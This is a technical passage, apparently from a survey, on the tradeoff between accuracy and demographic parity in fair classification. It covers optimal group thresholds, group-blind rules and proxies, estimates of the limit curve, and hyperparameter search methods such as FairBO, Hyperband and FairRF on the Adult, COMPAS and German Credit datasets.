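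On real data, too, accuracy falls faster as the limit on the parity gap gets tighter. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, set group thresholds on the Adult dataset using estimated scores. Tightening the limit from 0.14 to 0.12 lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while each further 0.02 reduction below 0.08 lowered it by 0.3 points.

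### When the model may not use group membership

A rule with two thresholds treats a man and a woman with the same $\eta$ differently, which the law may forbid. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, for example, bars employment discrimination based on protected characteristics such as sex. Many developers therefore use the group in training but withhold it when the model makes predictions.

The derivation still works, but the classifier has to replace the group with its probability given the other features $x$. Menon and Williamson showed that the best classifier then selects everyone with

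$$\eta(x) - c - \lambda\,\big(P(\text{group 1} \mid x) - \bar{c}\big) > 0.$$

Here $\eta(x)$ is the probability of a positive label given $x$ alone. For misclassification error, $c$ is 1/2, and for the parity gap, $\bar{c}$ is group 1's share of the population. The $\lambda$ in this formula equals the earlier one divided by $2\pi_1\pi_0$. People whose features make them more likely than average to be in group 1 face a higher threshold, and everybody else faces a lower one. If the features identify the group with certainty, the formula reduces to the two group thresholds. If the features are independent of the group, the correction is zero for everyone. None is needed in that case, because any classifier that uses only such features selects both groups at the same rate.

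In between, the added error depends on whose group the proxies reveal. A proxy is a feature that carries information about the group, such as a first name. In the uniform population, suppose that the model's only input is a test result $x$, and that a person with result $x$ has a positive label with probability $x$ in either group. Without a parity limit, the model still has an error of 0.2875 and a gap of 0.25. But the test result reveals the group only at the extremes, since everyone below 0.2 is in group 0, everyone above 0.8 is in group 1, and the two groups are equally common between those values.

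The threshold therefore stays at 1/2 for people with results between 0.2 and 0.8, and the classifier can close the gap only by changing its decisions for people at the extremes, whose labels are the most certain. At exact parity it selects people with results between 0.1 and 0.2, between 0.5 and 0.8, and above 0.9. It rejects everyone else, including people with results between 0.8 and 0.9. The error is 0.375, so parity raises the error by 0.0875, seven times the increase when the model has the group as an input.

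If the data also include a first name that reveals the group for a random half of the people in each group, the classifier can apply thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 to the two groups within that half and keep 0.5 for everyone else. Reaching parity then raises the error by 0.025.

| What the features reveal about the group | Whom the best rule selects at exact parity | Error | Added by parity |
|---|---|---|---|
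| Membership, for everybody | above 0.4 in group 0, above 0.6 in group 1 | 0.3000 | 0.0125 |
| Membership, for a random half | above 0.3 or 0.7 if the name reveals the group, otherwise above 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.0250 |
| Only what the test result implies | 0.1 to 0.2, 0.5 to 0.8, and above 0.9 | 0.3750 | 0.0875 |

In this population, better proxies for the group reduce the error that parity adds. Lipton and colleagues point out that this creates an incentive to add features that predict the group but have no bearing on the outcome. They also proved that a rule without access to the group can never be more accurate than group-specific thresholds with the same selection rates. It matches them when the proxies are perfect, but then it treats the groups as differently as a rule that uses the group directly would.

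Reaching parity through an imperfect proxy harms some of the people parity is meant to help. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants whose past hiring had depended only on years of work experience. Men averaged about 11 years and women about 5, and women tended to have longer hair. A method that used sex in training but not in prediction nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost their places because their hair was short, while some long-haired men with less experience gained places.

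They found the same effect in records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme, after biasing the data by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The features predicted sex only slightly better than chance. Of the 43 students the method newly rejected, 5 were women, all with features more typical of men.

These results are not a flaw of one training method. In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher (2024) proved that when predicting quantities such as salaries, the best rule under parity relies on an estimate of the hidden group, so it does not always keep people in the order of their predicted outcomes. They also found that for yes-or-no decisions, the best rule for a strict parity standard can accept a candidate whom the best rule for a lenient standard rejects.

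The rule is also harder to learn when the classifier doesn't know the group. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) shows that, under equal opportunity, $\lambda$ multiplies part of the error that comes from learning the rule on a limited sample. If the classifier knows the group, $\lambda$ stays bounded however tight the fairness limit, but if it has to infer the group, $\lambda$ grows in inverse proportion to the permitted gap in true positive rates for some populations. For the parity gap, too, $\lambda$ is guaranteed not to exceed the smaller group's share only if the classifier knows the group. In the example with the test result alone, $\lambda$ on the original scale is 0.4 at exact parity, compared with 0.1 for a classifier that knows the group.

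### What a hyperparameter can do to the curve

Tuning cannot take a model past the limit curve, although noise in a small validation set can make a model appear to beat it. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes the curve as a benchmark for trained models, much as the lowest possible error is the benchmark for accuracy alone.

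Most hyperparameters move a model towards the curve or away from it, because they affect how closely its scores follow $\eta$. Suppose that in the uniform population the regularisation is so strong that the model gives everyone their group's base rate, 0.4 or 0.6. With a threshold of 1/2, it rejects all of group 0 and selects all of group 1, for an error of 0.40 and a gap of 1. Weaker regularisation that lets the model score people in the same group differently could reduce the error to 0.2875 and the gap to 0.25. Tuning can reduce both the error and the gap at once only while the model is off the curve.

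Other settings, such as the penalty $\lambda$ and the weights on training examples, move a model along the curve. Changing $\lambda$ does not require retraining, since only the thresholds move. Zeng and colleagues proved, in their paper on linear disparity constraints, that the best classifier under a parity limit is also the best unconstrained classifier for suitably resampled data. In the uniform population, the resampling would count group 0's positives 1.5 times as heavily as its negatives, and group 1's negatives 1.5 times as heavily as its positives. An ideal learner with the ordinary threshold of 1/2 would then make the same decisions as thresholds of 0.4 for group 0 and 0.6 for group 1 on the original data.

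Changing the features or the labels moves the curve. Withholding group membership changes the features, so a model tuned without it has a different lowest attainable error. In the example, using the test result alone raises that error at exact parity from 0.30 to 0.375, and no hyperparameter search can remove the difference. Moving Adult's income cut-off changes the labels, and with them everyone's $\eta$.

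Better features lower the curve but can increase the error that parity adds. If new features determined every label in the uniform population, the lowest error without a parity limit would fall from 0.2875 to zero, and the parity gap at that error would fall from 0.25 to 0.20. At exact parity, the lowest error would fall from 0.30 to 0.10, the minimum the base-rate bound allows. Parity would therefore add 0.10 to the error instead of 0.0125.

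## How far trained models are from the limit

A trained model's shortfall is the difference between its error and the lowest error attainable at the same parity gap. In the uniform population of the last section, the lowest attainable error at a gap of 0.05 is 0.2955, so a model with that gap and an error of 0.32 has a shortfall of 0.0245. Better training or tuning can remove only this 0.0245 at that gap, because the remaining error comes from the data.

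*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) makes the same division. Aleatoric discrimination lies in the data, and the limit curve measures it. Epistemic discrimination comes from modelling choices, and a model's distance from the curve measures it. On real data the curve is unknown, so researchers must estimate it, and the measured distance depends heavily on the estimation method.

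### A ceiling on accuracy

A better model than those already trained may exist, so Wang and colleagues compute a limit that no classifier can exceed. They describe a classifier by four numbers, the true and false positive rates of each group. Together with the group sizes and base rates, these determine the error, the parity gap and most other group fairness measures. Not every set of four rates is achievable, because the features may not carry enough information.

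A 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell identifies which ones are possible. A gambler who bets on each person's recorded label can do at least as well on average with the features as with only the classifier's prediction, because the prediction is computed from the features. In the uniform population, a gambler who sees the features and wins 1 for each correct bet can win at most 0.7125 per bet on average. A gambler who copies the predictions wins an average equal to the classifier's accuracy, so no classifier can be more than 71.25% accurate there.

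Changing the payoffs gives a ceiling on accuracy under parity. Suppose a bet on "positive" earns 0.2 more if the person is in group 0 and 0.2 less if the person is in group 1. The best strategy using the features then wins 0.70 on average. A gambler who copies a classifier with exact parity gets the bonus as often as the penalty, so their average winnings still equal the classifier's accuracy. No classifier with exact parity can therefore be more than 70% accurate, which matches the 0.30 error from the group thresholds.

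Blackwell's theorem also guarantees that some classifier achieves any four rates that pass every such test. There are infinitely many tests, so the algorithm adds them one at a time.

1. Find the four rates with the highest accuracy that meet the fairness limit.
2. Search for the bet that these rates fail by the widest margin.
3. Add that bet as a constraint and go back to step 1.

Wang and colleagues ran 20 rounds, with up to six options per bet. Each round can only lower the ceiling, so stopping early leaves it too high. The first round ignores the features, and the ceiling after it was close to 100% at every limit on equalized odds. They point out that *FACT*, the 2020 paper on such fronts, used this looser ceiling.

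### Results on Adult and COMPAS

The method can handle demographic parity, but Wang and colleagues' plots for Adult and COMPAS use equalized odds, measured as the largest difference between groups in true positive rate or false positive rate. They include demographic parity only as an extra constraint in an experiment on American high-school students' mathematics scores.

On both datasets, two existing methods, reductions and FairProjection, came close to the ceiling. The reductions method turns a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training problems with reweighted examples, while FairProjection adjusts a finished model's scores. The true limit lies between the ceiling and the trained models' performance, so a narrow gap means that the ceiling is a tight estimate of the limit and that the models fall only slightly short of it.

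This is weaker evidence about new cases than it seems, because Wang and colleagues trained on the whole dataset and drew the test cases from it, to keep sampling error out of the comparison. Their models therefore could not lose accuracy by fitting chance patterns, and preventing that loss is one of the main purposes of tuning. They also gave the models only six features on Adult, with age and working hours grouped into bands.

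Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, measured demographic parity on held-out data from Adult. They trained a single neural network that takes the weight of the fairness penalty as an extra input, so one training run gives a curve of parity gap against accuracy. They then used a tenth of the data to put 95% confidence intervals around the smallest gap that neural networks can reach at each accuracy.

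The upper end of the interval is easy to justify. If the network is almost certainly at least 83% accurate with a gap of at most 0.06, then the smallest gap possible at 83% accuracy is almost certainly at most 0.06, even if the network is badly trained. A rival with the same accuracy and a gap of 0.10 is then suboptimal. The lower end is less secure because it depends on how close the network is to the best one. Taufiq and colleagues trained two more networks in the ordinary way and shifted the lower end down until the interval covered them.

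The table gives the share of each method's results that were suboptimal.

| Method | Parity, Adult | Equalized odds, Adult | Equalized odds, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary that tries to predict the group | 91% | 64% | 0% |
| Reductions | 87% | 93% | 30% |
| Log-sigmoid penalty on score differences | 73% | 35% | 55% |
| Adjustment of a finished model's scores | 67% | 60% | 15% |
| Linear penalty on score differences | 40% | 60% | 21% |
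| Penalty on smoothed selection rates | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate network for each penalty weight | 3% | 0% | 3% |

The reductions method was near the limit in Wang and colleagues' experiments but mostly suboptimal here. The fairness measure does not explain the difference, since the method also did badly on Adult under equalized odds. Held-out data probably explains part of it. Another part is that the table counts suboptimal results without showing how far they fell short. A tenth of Adult is nearly 5,000 people, so an error of 0.15 has a margin of about one percentage point, and a method can count as suboptimal when it falls only a point or two short. A tenth of COMPAS is 600 to 700 people and the margin is between three and four points, which may be why fewer methods fail there.

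For parity on Adult, somebody using an adversary could probably do better by switching methods. Training a separate network for each of 40 penalty weights leaves little room for improvement with neural networks. The intervals don't show whether another kind of model, such as boosted trees, would do better.

On images the measured shortfalls are larger. Dehdashtian and colleagues estimated the limits by training a network under a range of fairness penalties. In one test, predicting sex from photographs with parity across seven racial groups, they estimated the limit at 94.4% accuracy with a parity violation of 3.1 points. Three existing methods reached between 91.4% and 93.3% accuracy, with violations of about 6 points. Dehdashtian and colleagues fitted their estimate on all the data without a test set, so some of this gap may be the usual drop in performance on new data.

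Dehdashtian and colleagues also evaluated more than 1,000 public image models that nobody had tuned for these tasks. When the task was to recognise high cheekbones, the best models reached the estimated limit only where the parity gap was above 20 points. Some models went past the estimated limit when predicting sex, probably in the plot for equalized odds. Dehdashtian and colleagues attribute this to the extra data those models had trained on. The estimate may also have been too pessimistic, since they acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find the best curve.

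### Estimating the curve from probability labels

Sharma and colleagues estimate the limit using only each person's group and a probability label, meaning a value for $\eta$. They don't need to train a classifier or look at any features, because the group thresholds depend only on group and $\eta$.

1. Split the people into two sets, and use the first to estimate each group's share of the population, $\hat\pi_a$.
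2. For a given $\lambda$, calculate the thresholds $\frac{1}{2} \pm \lambda/(2\hat\pi_a)$, and replace any value below 0 or above 1 with 0 or 1.
3. Apply the thresholds to the second set. A person with probability label $c$ counts as $1-c$ errors if selected and $c$ errors if rejected. The average is the estimated error, and the difference between the groups' selection rates is the estimated gap.
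4. Start at $\lambda = 0$. If the gap is already small enough, stop. Otherwise try the midpoint between zero and the larger group's population share.
5. If the group that started with the higher selection rate is still ahead, search the upper half of the range next. If it has fallen behind, search the lower half. Repeat until the gap is small enough.

Each $\lambda$ the search tries gives one point on the curve. In the uniform population, the search would try 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.094, and close in on the correct value of 0.1. The update in step 5 of the pseudocode in the paper's appendix is reversed, so it contradicts the paper's lemma that the gap shrinks as $\lambda$ grows.

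Sharma and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of data, separately for demographic parity and equal opportunity. They calculated the true probabilities for the synthetic data and estimated them for a set of images by averaging the judgements of about 50 people per image. For Adult, they took the probabilities from a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features.

Under demographic parity, the paper's estimated curve had lower error than three competing methods on all the data, averaged over five runs. The three were the reductions method; OxonFair, which tunes group thresholds on validation data; and Fairret, which adds a fairness penalty to training. The paper plots the distances between the curves but gives no numbers for them. Many of the competing curves already had too much error at the end where no fairness limit applies, so some of their shortfall is ordinary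 prediction error unrelated to parity.

A fourth method, MIFPO, gave an even lower curve for parity in almost every case. It optimises a substitute objective, and Sharma and colleagues argue that its curve is a lower bound that classifiers may not be able to reach. The synthetic data support this argument, because their own estimate should be close to the true limit when the probability labels are exact. The same check is not possible on Adult, and how far a model falls short there depends on which of the two curves it is compared with.

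### Errors in the estimated limit

Probability labels from a fitted model contain that model's errors. Suppose a model for the uniform population is overconfident and doubles every probability's distance from 1/2, so that 0.6 becomes 0.7 and anything above 0.75 becomes 1. The estimated minimum error without a parity limit is then 0.156, but the true minimum is 0.2875. An optimal classifier would appear to have a shortfall of 0.13, which tuning could not reduce. If the model is instead underconfident and moves every probability halfway towards the group's base rate, the estimate is 0.375, and a good classifier would have a lower error than the estimated minimum.

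Even a well-calibrated logistic regression gives the limit only for classifiers that use just its score and the group. If it misses patterns that a more flexible model could find, the true limit is lower, and trained models are further from it than they appear. Sharma and colleagues had little choice but to estimate the limit this way, since none of the standard fairness datasets has probability labels.

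Threshold estimates are noisy for small groups because computing them involves dividing by the group's share of the population. For $\lambda = 0.08$, the paper's formula guarantees a threshold accurate to within 0.01, with 95% probability, from a sample of about 2,200 people if the group is half the population and about 1.4 million if it is a tenth. The guarantee is very cautious. An ordinary sampling-error calculation suggests that about 55,000 people would be enough for the smaller group, but that is still more than the Adult dataset contains.

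The estimate also assumes that the classifier has each person's group as an input. In the earlier example, where the test result is the only input, the best possible group-blind model would appear to fall 0.075 short of the limit at exact parity. Sharma and colleagues leave a group-blind version to future work. Wang and colleagues' ceiling applies whether or not the features include the group, though their experiments included it.

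### When better data would help more than tuning

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of worse data for one group. They erased each feature value with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70% for women in Adult and Black defendants in COMPAS, and 10% for men and white defendants. They replaced the missing values with each feature's most common value. As more values went missing, the estimated ceiling and the accuracy of the reductions method both fell. These results are also for equalized odds.

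A calculation for the uniform population suggests that parity behaves similarly. Suppose half of group 0 lose every feature except group membership, and the input marks who they are. The classifier's best estimate for each of them is the group's base rate of 0.4, so without a parity limit it rejects them all. The gap rises from 0.25 to about 0.44 and the error from 0.2875 to 0.316. To reach parity, the classifier has to select half of these people at random, which raises the error to 0.35. Parity now adds 0.034 to the error, nearly three times as much as before.

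Dehdashtian and colleagues suggest using a model's distance from the limit to decide whether to look for better optimisation or better data. If the model is far from the limit, a different method, more tuning or more training data may help. Fallah and colleagues work out how best to divide a training sample between the groups, though their fairness measure is based on the groups' errors rather than on demographic parity.

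If the shortfall is small on held-out data and the limit is defined for the same features the model uses, further tuning can reduce the error only slightly. A lower error at the same parity gap then requires other data, labels or features. In the example with missing features, a perfectly tuned model has an error of 0.35 at parity, and only recovering those features would lower it to 0.30.

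## Experiments that tune for low error and a small parity gap

Finding hyperparameters that bring a model close to the limit curve requires training a model with each candidate setting and measuring its error and parity gap. Training takes time, so a search is usually limited to tens or hundreds of settings. Search methods differ in how they pick the next setting and how they handle two measures instead of one.

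### Random search and weighted sums

In random search, a person sets a range for each hyperparameter, and a program draws settings from those ranges, trains a model with each and records the model's error and parity gap. Measuring the gap as well as the error doesn't change how the search runs. At the end, the program keeps the models that no other model dominates. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, recommend random search as a baseline because it is often surprisingly hard to beat. It also works better than a grid when only a few hyperparameters matter. If only one of seven matters, a grid with three values for each has 2,187 settings but tries only three values of that one, while 100 random settings try up to 100.

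Many other methods need a single number to minimise, the simplest being a weighted sum, error + $w$ × gap. The program minimises this sum for several values of $w$. For the ideal classifier, varying $w$ traces the whole limit curve, because that curve never rises above a straight line between two of its points. The curve for a collection of trained models need not have this property.

Suppose a search has found three models.

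| Model | Error | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| X | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

No model here dominates another. Model X has a lower weighted sum than model 1 only if $w$ is above 0.33, and than model 4 only if $w$ is below 0.18. No weight meets both conditions, so minimizing the weighted sum never selects X, however many weights the program tries. On a plot, X lies above the straight line between models 1 and 4, where the front is not convex.

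X is unnecessary for someone willing to decide partly at random. Applying model 4 to a random third of cases and model 1 to the rest gives the same error of 0.16 with a gap of at most 0.143. Perrone and colleagues object that a randomised classifier may accept an applicant at one time and refuse the same applicant at another.

Other ways of combining the measures can reach X without randomness. The Tchebycheff rule weights a model's shortfalls from the best error and the best gap, then scores the model by the larger result. The best error above is 0.15 and the best gap is 0.05. If error counts five times as much as the gap, model 1 scores 0.14, model 4 scores 0.15 and X scores 0.11, so X wins because a lower score is better. ParEGO, a widely used search method, applies such a rule with randomly drawn weights to explore different parts of the front. Minimizing error under a limit on the gap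 can also reach X. With a limit of 0.17, for example, this selects X from the three models.

### Bayesian optimisation with a parity limit

Random search ignores its own results, while Bayesian optimisation uses them to choose the next setting. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the settings tried so far. For an untried setting, the Gaussian process gives a predicted error and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. The program then calculates the expected improvement,

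$$EI(x) = E[\max(0,\; f_{\text{best}} - f(x))],$$

where $f(x)$ is the error of setting $x$ and $f_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest error so far. Results worse than the current best count as zero. A setting can score well because its predicted error is low or because its error is so uncertain that it might turn out low.

Perrone and colleagues' method, FairBO, fits a second Gaussian process to the parity gap, $c(x)$, and tries the setting with the highest value of

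$$EI(x) \times P(c(x) \le \varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted gap and $f_{\text{best}}$ now means the lowest error among settings that meet the limit. Suppose that this error is 0.18, the limit is 0.05, and the program is comparing two untried settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted error (standard deviation) | 0.160 (0.010) | 0.175 (0.010) |
| Expected improvement | 0.0201 | 0.0070 |
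| Predicted gap (standard deviation) | 0.08 (0.02) | 0.04 (0.02) |
| Probability of meeting the limit | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Product | 0.0013 | 0.0048 |

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would train A next, but FairBO trains B. Until a setting has met the fairness limit, there is no $f_{\text{best}}$, so FairBO starts by maximising only the probability of meeting the limit. If there are several fairness limits, it can multiply the probabilities of meeting each one.

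This focus requires someone to choose the limit before seeing what is attainable. Perrone and colleagues argue that laws and regulations often supply one. If nobody can name a limit, searching for the whole Pareto front lets the user choose a trade-off afterwards.

### FairBO on three datasets

Perrone and colleagues tuned their four types of model on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. They compared FairBO with random search and with ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which minimises only error. All three methods started from the same five random settings.

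An example on recidivism data shows that hyperparameters alone can substantially change the parity gap. Among models with randomly drawn hyperparameters, one random forest had an accuracy of 0.69 and a gap of 0.13, while another had an accuracy of 0.67 and a gap of 0.04. The second model's gap was about 70% smaller, and its accuracy was two percentage points lower. With a validation set of around 2,000 COMPAS defendants, each measured gap has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But these two models were picked from many, so the improvement may be smaller on new defendants.

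The search method mattered most when the limit was tight. With random forests on Adult and a limit of 0.05, FairBO reached a good solution five times faster than random search. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation sometimes kept refining accurate models with large gaps and found nothing within the limit. In one example run, the only models that random search found within the limit had an accuracy of about 0.763, the same as predicting a low income for everybody. Perrone and colleagues expect all three methods to find similar models if the budget is large enough, so the methods should differ in how fast they search rather than in the lowest error they can reach. With a looser limit of 0.15, errors were lower and FairBO still did well against the other two.

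FairBO then tried 100 settings of a linear model, with a limit of 0.1 on the parity gap. The best model within the limit had an error of 0.175 on Adult, 0.196 on German Credit and 0.307 on COMPAS. Those errors were competitive with those of methods designed specifically for fairness.

FairBO could also enforce several limits together. For random forests on Adult, Perrone and colleagues first limited the difference in false positive rates to 0.05, then added the same limit for true positive rates and finally for selection rates. Accuracy fell relatively little. The arithmetic of selection rates helps explain why these limits are compatible. If both groups had identical true and false positive rates, the parity gap would be the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, multiplied by Adult's base-rate gap of 0.197. The permitted differences in true and false positive rates can offset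 up to 0.05 of this gap, and the parity limit allows another 0.05. All three limits can therefore hold if the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by no more than about 0.5, which rules out very accurate classifiers but still allows useful ones.

Searching for a whole front was less efficient when only one part of it mattered. When each method tried the same number of settings on Adult, ParEGO and a similar method from the Dragonfly software library found better fronts overall than FairBO. But their models with gaps of at most 0.05 were worse than FairBO's, because many of the settings they tried produced models with larger gaps.

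### Hypervolume

To compare fronts, researchers most often summarize each one with a single number, its dominated hypervolume. With two measures, this is the area of all points that some model on the front dominates, up to a reference point that marks the worst results of interest. A larger area is better. Karl and colleagues note that if one front dominates another, its hypervolume is larger.

Take the Pareto front from the first section, with errors of 0.15, 0.16 and 0.18 and gaps of 0.19, 0.12 and 0.05. With a reference point of 1 for both error and gap, the area splits into three strips:

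$$0.01 \times 0.81 + 0.02 \times 0.88 + 0.82 \times 0.95 = 0.805.$$

Each strip runs from one model's error to the next one's, and its height is one minus the smallest gap available at that error.

The choice of reference point affects how large a difference in hypervolume looks. With the reference point at an error of 1 and a gap of 1, removing the middle model lowers the hypervolume from 0.805 to 0.803, a loss of 0.2%. With the reference point at an error of 0.25 and a gap of 0.20, the hypervolume falls from 0.0122 to 0.0108, a loss of 11%. The absolute loss is the same 0.0014, but the distant reference point adds a large area that almost any model dominates. A classifier that gives everybody the same label, with an error of 0.25 and no gap, already has a hypervolume of 0.75 with that reference point. Researchers therefore often place the reference point at the worst values on the front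 or slightly beyond them.

Hypervolume ranks fronts against each other but does not measure their distance from the limit curve. As *Fairness vs Performance* points out, learning methods that search for such fronts do not guarantee that their models are optimal among all conceivable classifiers.

### Random search against more advanced methods

In *Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization with Application to Fairness*, Schmucker, Donini and colleagues (2020) used hypervolume to compare searches on Adult and COMPAS. They tuned boosted trees with seven hyperparameters and neural networks with ten.

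| Boosted trees | Range | Neural networks | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trees | 1 to 256 | Number of layers | 1 to 4 |
| Maximum depth | 1 to 16 | Neurons in each layer | 2 to 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 to 1 | Initial learning rate | 0.000001 to 0.01 |
| Two penalties on large weights | 0.001 to 1,000 | Penalty on large weights | 0.000001 to 0.1 |
| Minimum gain for a split | 0 to 0.1 | Two settings that average past training steps | 0.001 to 0.99 |
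| Share of rows for each tree | 0.01 to 1 | Tolerance for stopping | 0.00001 to 0.01 |

These ranges run from models so simple that they hardly distinguish between people, such as a single tree with one split, to models complex enough to overfit. A search can therefore find models with small gaps, though possibly with high error.

In a first comparison, Schmucker and colleagues gave each method 80 settings, repeated the runs with five random seeds and set the reference point at an error and a gap of 1. Random search and a simple method that minimised a randomly weighted sum of the measures did about as well as ParEGO and three more elaborate methods. The distant reference point may partly explain the similar results, because it makes differences between good fronts look small. The methods differed more in speed. On artificial test functions, random search needed 0.01 seconds to choose its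 next setting, ParEGO about 20 seconds and the slowest method more than five minutes.

Schmucker and colleagues concluded that computing time was better used to train more models, so they adapted Hyperband, a form of random search that stops poor settings early. For boosted trees, with at most 256 trees per model, Hyperband's first round works roughly as follows.

1. Draw 243 settings at random and train each for a single tree.
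2. Keep the best 81 settings and train them up to three trees each.
3. Keep the best third again and triple the number of trees, and repeat until one model has all 256.

Each stage takes about as much compute as training one full model, so the program can try 243 settings with the compute needed to fully train six. Some settings start slowly and do well later, and early stopping would discard them. Hyperband therefore runs further rounds with fewer settings and longer initial training. The last round trains six settings to the end.

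Hyperband normally ranks the settings at each stage by validation error. To rank them by both error and parity gap, Schmucker and colleagues gave every setting 100 random pairs of weights and scored it by the lowest weighted combination that any pair produced. A setting survives if it does well under at least one balance of error and gap. The rule also favours trivial models. A model that gives everybody the same label has a gap of zero, so a pair with nearly all the weight on the gap gives it a score close to zero and ranks it ahead of accurate models.

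The search still produced better fronts than the other methods, with a larger hypervolume and more models to choose from, in about a tenth of the computing time. One likely reason is that the front can include models from every stage. A boosted model that stops after a few trees is heavily regularised, and in Perrone and colleagues' experiments the settings that control regularisation tended to affect the parity gap most.

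### Errors at a parity gap of at most 0.1

The table shows the lowest validation error that each search found within the limit. Only FairBO's linear model has a search result for German Credit, because the other models' figures come from Schmucker and colleagues, who did not use that dataset.

| Search method | Model | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBO | linear | 0.175 | 0.196 | 0.307 |
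| FairBO | neural network | 0.167 | | 0.316 |
| FairBO | boosted trees | 0.160 | | 0.313 |
| Adapted Hyperband | neural network | 0.168 | | 0.324 |
| Adapted Hyperband | boosted trees | 0.159 | | 0.310 |
| None, same label for everybody | | about 0.25 | 0.30 | about 0.45 |

For boosted trees, the two search methods differ by 0.001 on Adult and 0.003 on COMPAS. The type of model matters more on Adult, where the error of boosted trees is 1.6 points lower than that of linear models. On COMPAS, linear models do slightly better than boosted trees. Given enough search time, the choice of search algorithm seems to affect the attainable error less than the choice of model does.

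The table does not show how much the limit raises error, because it has no row for the best model without one. For a rough comparison, Zhao and Gordon's ordinary neural network had an error of 0.157 and a gap of 0.189 on Adult. Tuned boosted trees had almost the same error and a gap at most about half as large. Some of that advantage comes from using a different kind of model, and some may come from differences in how the two teams scored their results.

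Schmucker and colleagues, like Perrone and colleagues, reported errors and gaps on the validation split they had used to choose their models, so both studies' figures are probably lower than they would be on new data. The studies are also not independent, since all five people who wrote the Hyperband study also worked on FairBO.

Later work uses separate data to choose a model and to evaluate it. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) describes a search that tries a grid of weights, finds the Pareto front on validation data and discards models whose error exceeds a tolerance. The researchers then retrain the chosen model on the full training set and evaluate it once on test data. They measure the average size of prediction errors and a difference between score distributions, but the same procedure would work for misclassification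 error and the parity gap. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes statistical tests for keeping one measure below a limit while minimising another.

### Evolutionary search on held-out data

d'Alosio, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *FairRF*, search for random forests with high accuracy and a small parity gap, and they report results on a test set. Their method is an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with 50 random settings, trains a forest with each and ranks the forests by dominance. It creates new settings by combining parts of two good ones and randomly changing some values, and it repeats this for 25 generations. Such a search can find parts of a front that are not convex, but according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), it scales poorly to large neural networks, where weighted sums are the usual choice.

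FairRF also changes the training data. For each candidate, it flips the recorded group, such as sex, in between 10% and 100% of the training examples. At 50%, the recorded sex carries no information, so the forest cannot learn to use it. At 100%, the forest learns any direct effect of sex in reverse, so on the unchanged test data it favours the group that an ordinary forest would disadvantage. Improvements in the gap therefore come from both the tuning and the data changes.

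The table shows test results for FairRF and two baselines, written as error / parity gap. The grid search tuned forests on unchanged data. The random search drew from the same space as FairRF, including the flips. All figures are means over 20 repetitions, and those for FairRF are also averaged over the models on its front.

| Dataset and groups | Grid search | Random search | FairRF |
|---|---|---|---|
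| Adult, sex | 0.159 / 0.191 | 0.158 / 0.180 | 0.144 / 0.164 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.351 / 0.150 | 0.347 / 0.152 | 0.329 / 0.150 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.351 / 0.170 | 0.342 / 0.124 | 0.332 / 0.088 |
| German Credit, age | 0.246 / 0.128 | 0.256 / 0.096 | 0.244 / 0.058 |
| German Credit, sex | 0.246 / 0.061 | 0.253 / 0.057 | 0.251 / 0.046 |

FairRF beats random search on both measures in every row, though sometimes by very little. Its advantage over the grid search is harder to interpret. The grid search covered the same forest settings and optimized only accuracy, so it should not have clearly higher error than FairRF, which also minimized the parity gap. On Adult its error is 1.5 points higher, which suggests that the grid search was a weak baseline.

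On Adult, the average gap between men and women remains at 0.164, far above the 0.05 that FairBO achieved with the same type of model. One possible explanation is that FairRF searched only forests with a maximum depth of at least 10, so it could not try the shallow trees that would regularise the forest strongly.

The baselines also show how far validation error can understate test error. On German Credit, d'Alosio and colleagues' tuned logistic regression, a linear model, had a test error of 0.252 with no limit on the gap. FairBO's best linear model had a validation error of 0.196 with the gap limited to 0.1. Limiting the gap can't lower the best attainable error, so the difference must come from the set-up. The two teams prepared the data differently, but FairBO's error is probably also lower because it used the same 300 rows to choose the best of 100 models and to score that model.

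### Searching whole pipelines

A classifier's errors and selection rates depend on its hyperparameters and on how the data are prepared before training, which can include rescaling features, grouping values into bands, selecting features or rebalancing the classes. *HAMLET4Fairness* (Giovanelli, Pisano and Calegari, 2026) uses ParEGO to tune these steps together with the classifier and a bias-reduction step. Users can add rules, such as requiring the bias-reduction step to come first, and the program proposes new rules based on patterns in its results.

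Each version of the search ran for 60 minutes on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. On each dataset, at least one version that used rules did as well as or better than a search without rules. Prewritten rules helped most in the first ten minutes, when the search had few results to learn from. On Adult and COMPAS, a combination of prewritten and discovered rules reached the largest hypervolume.

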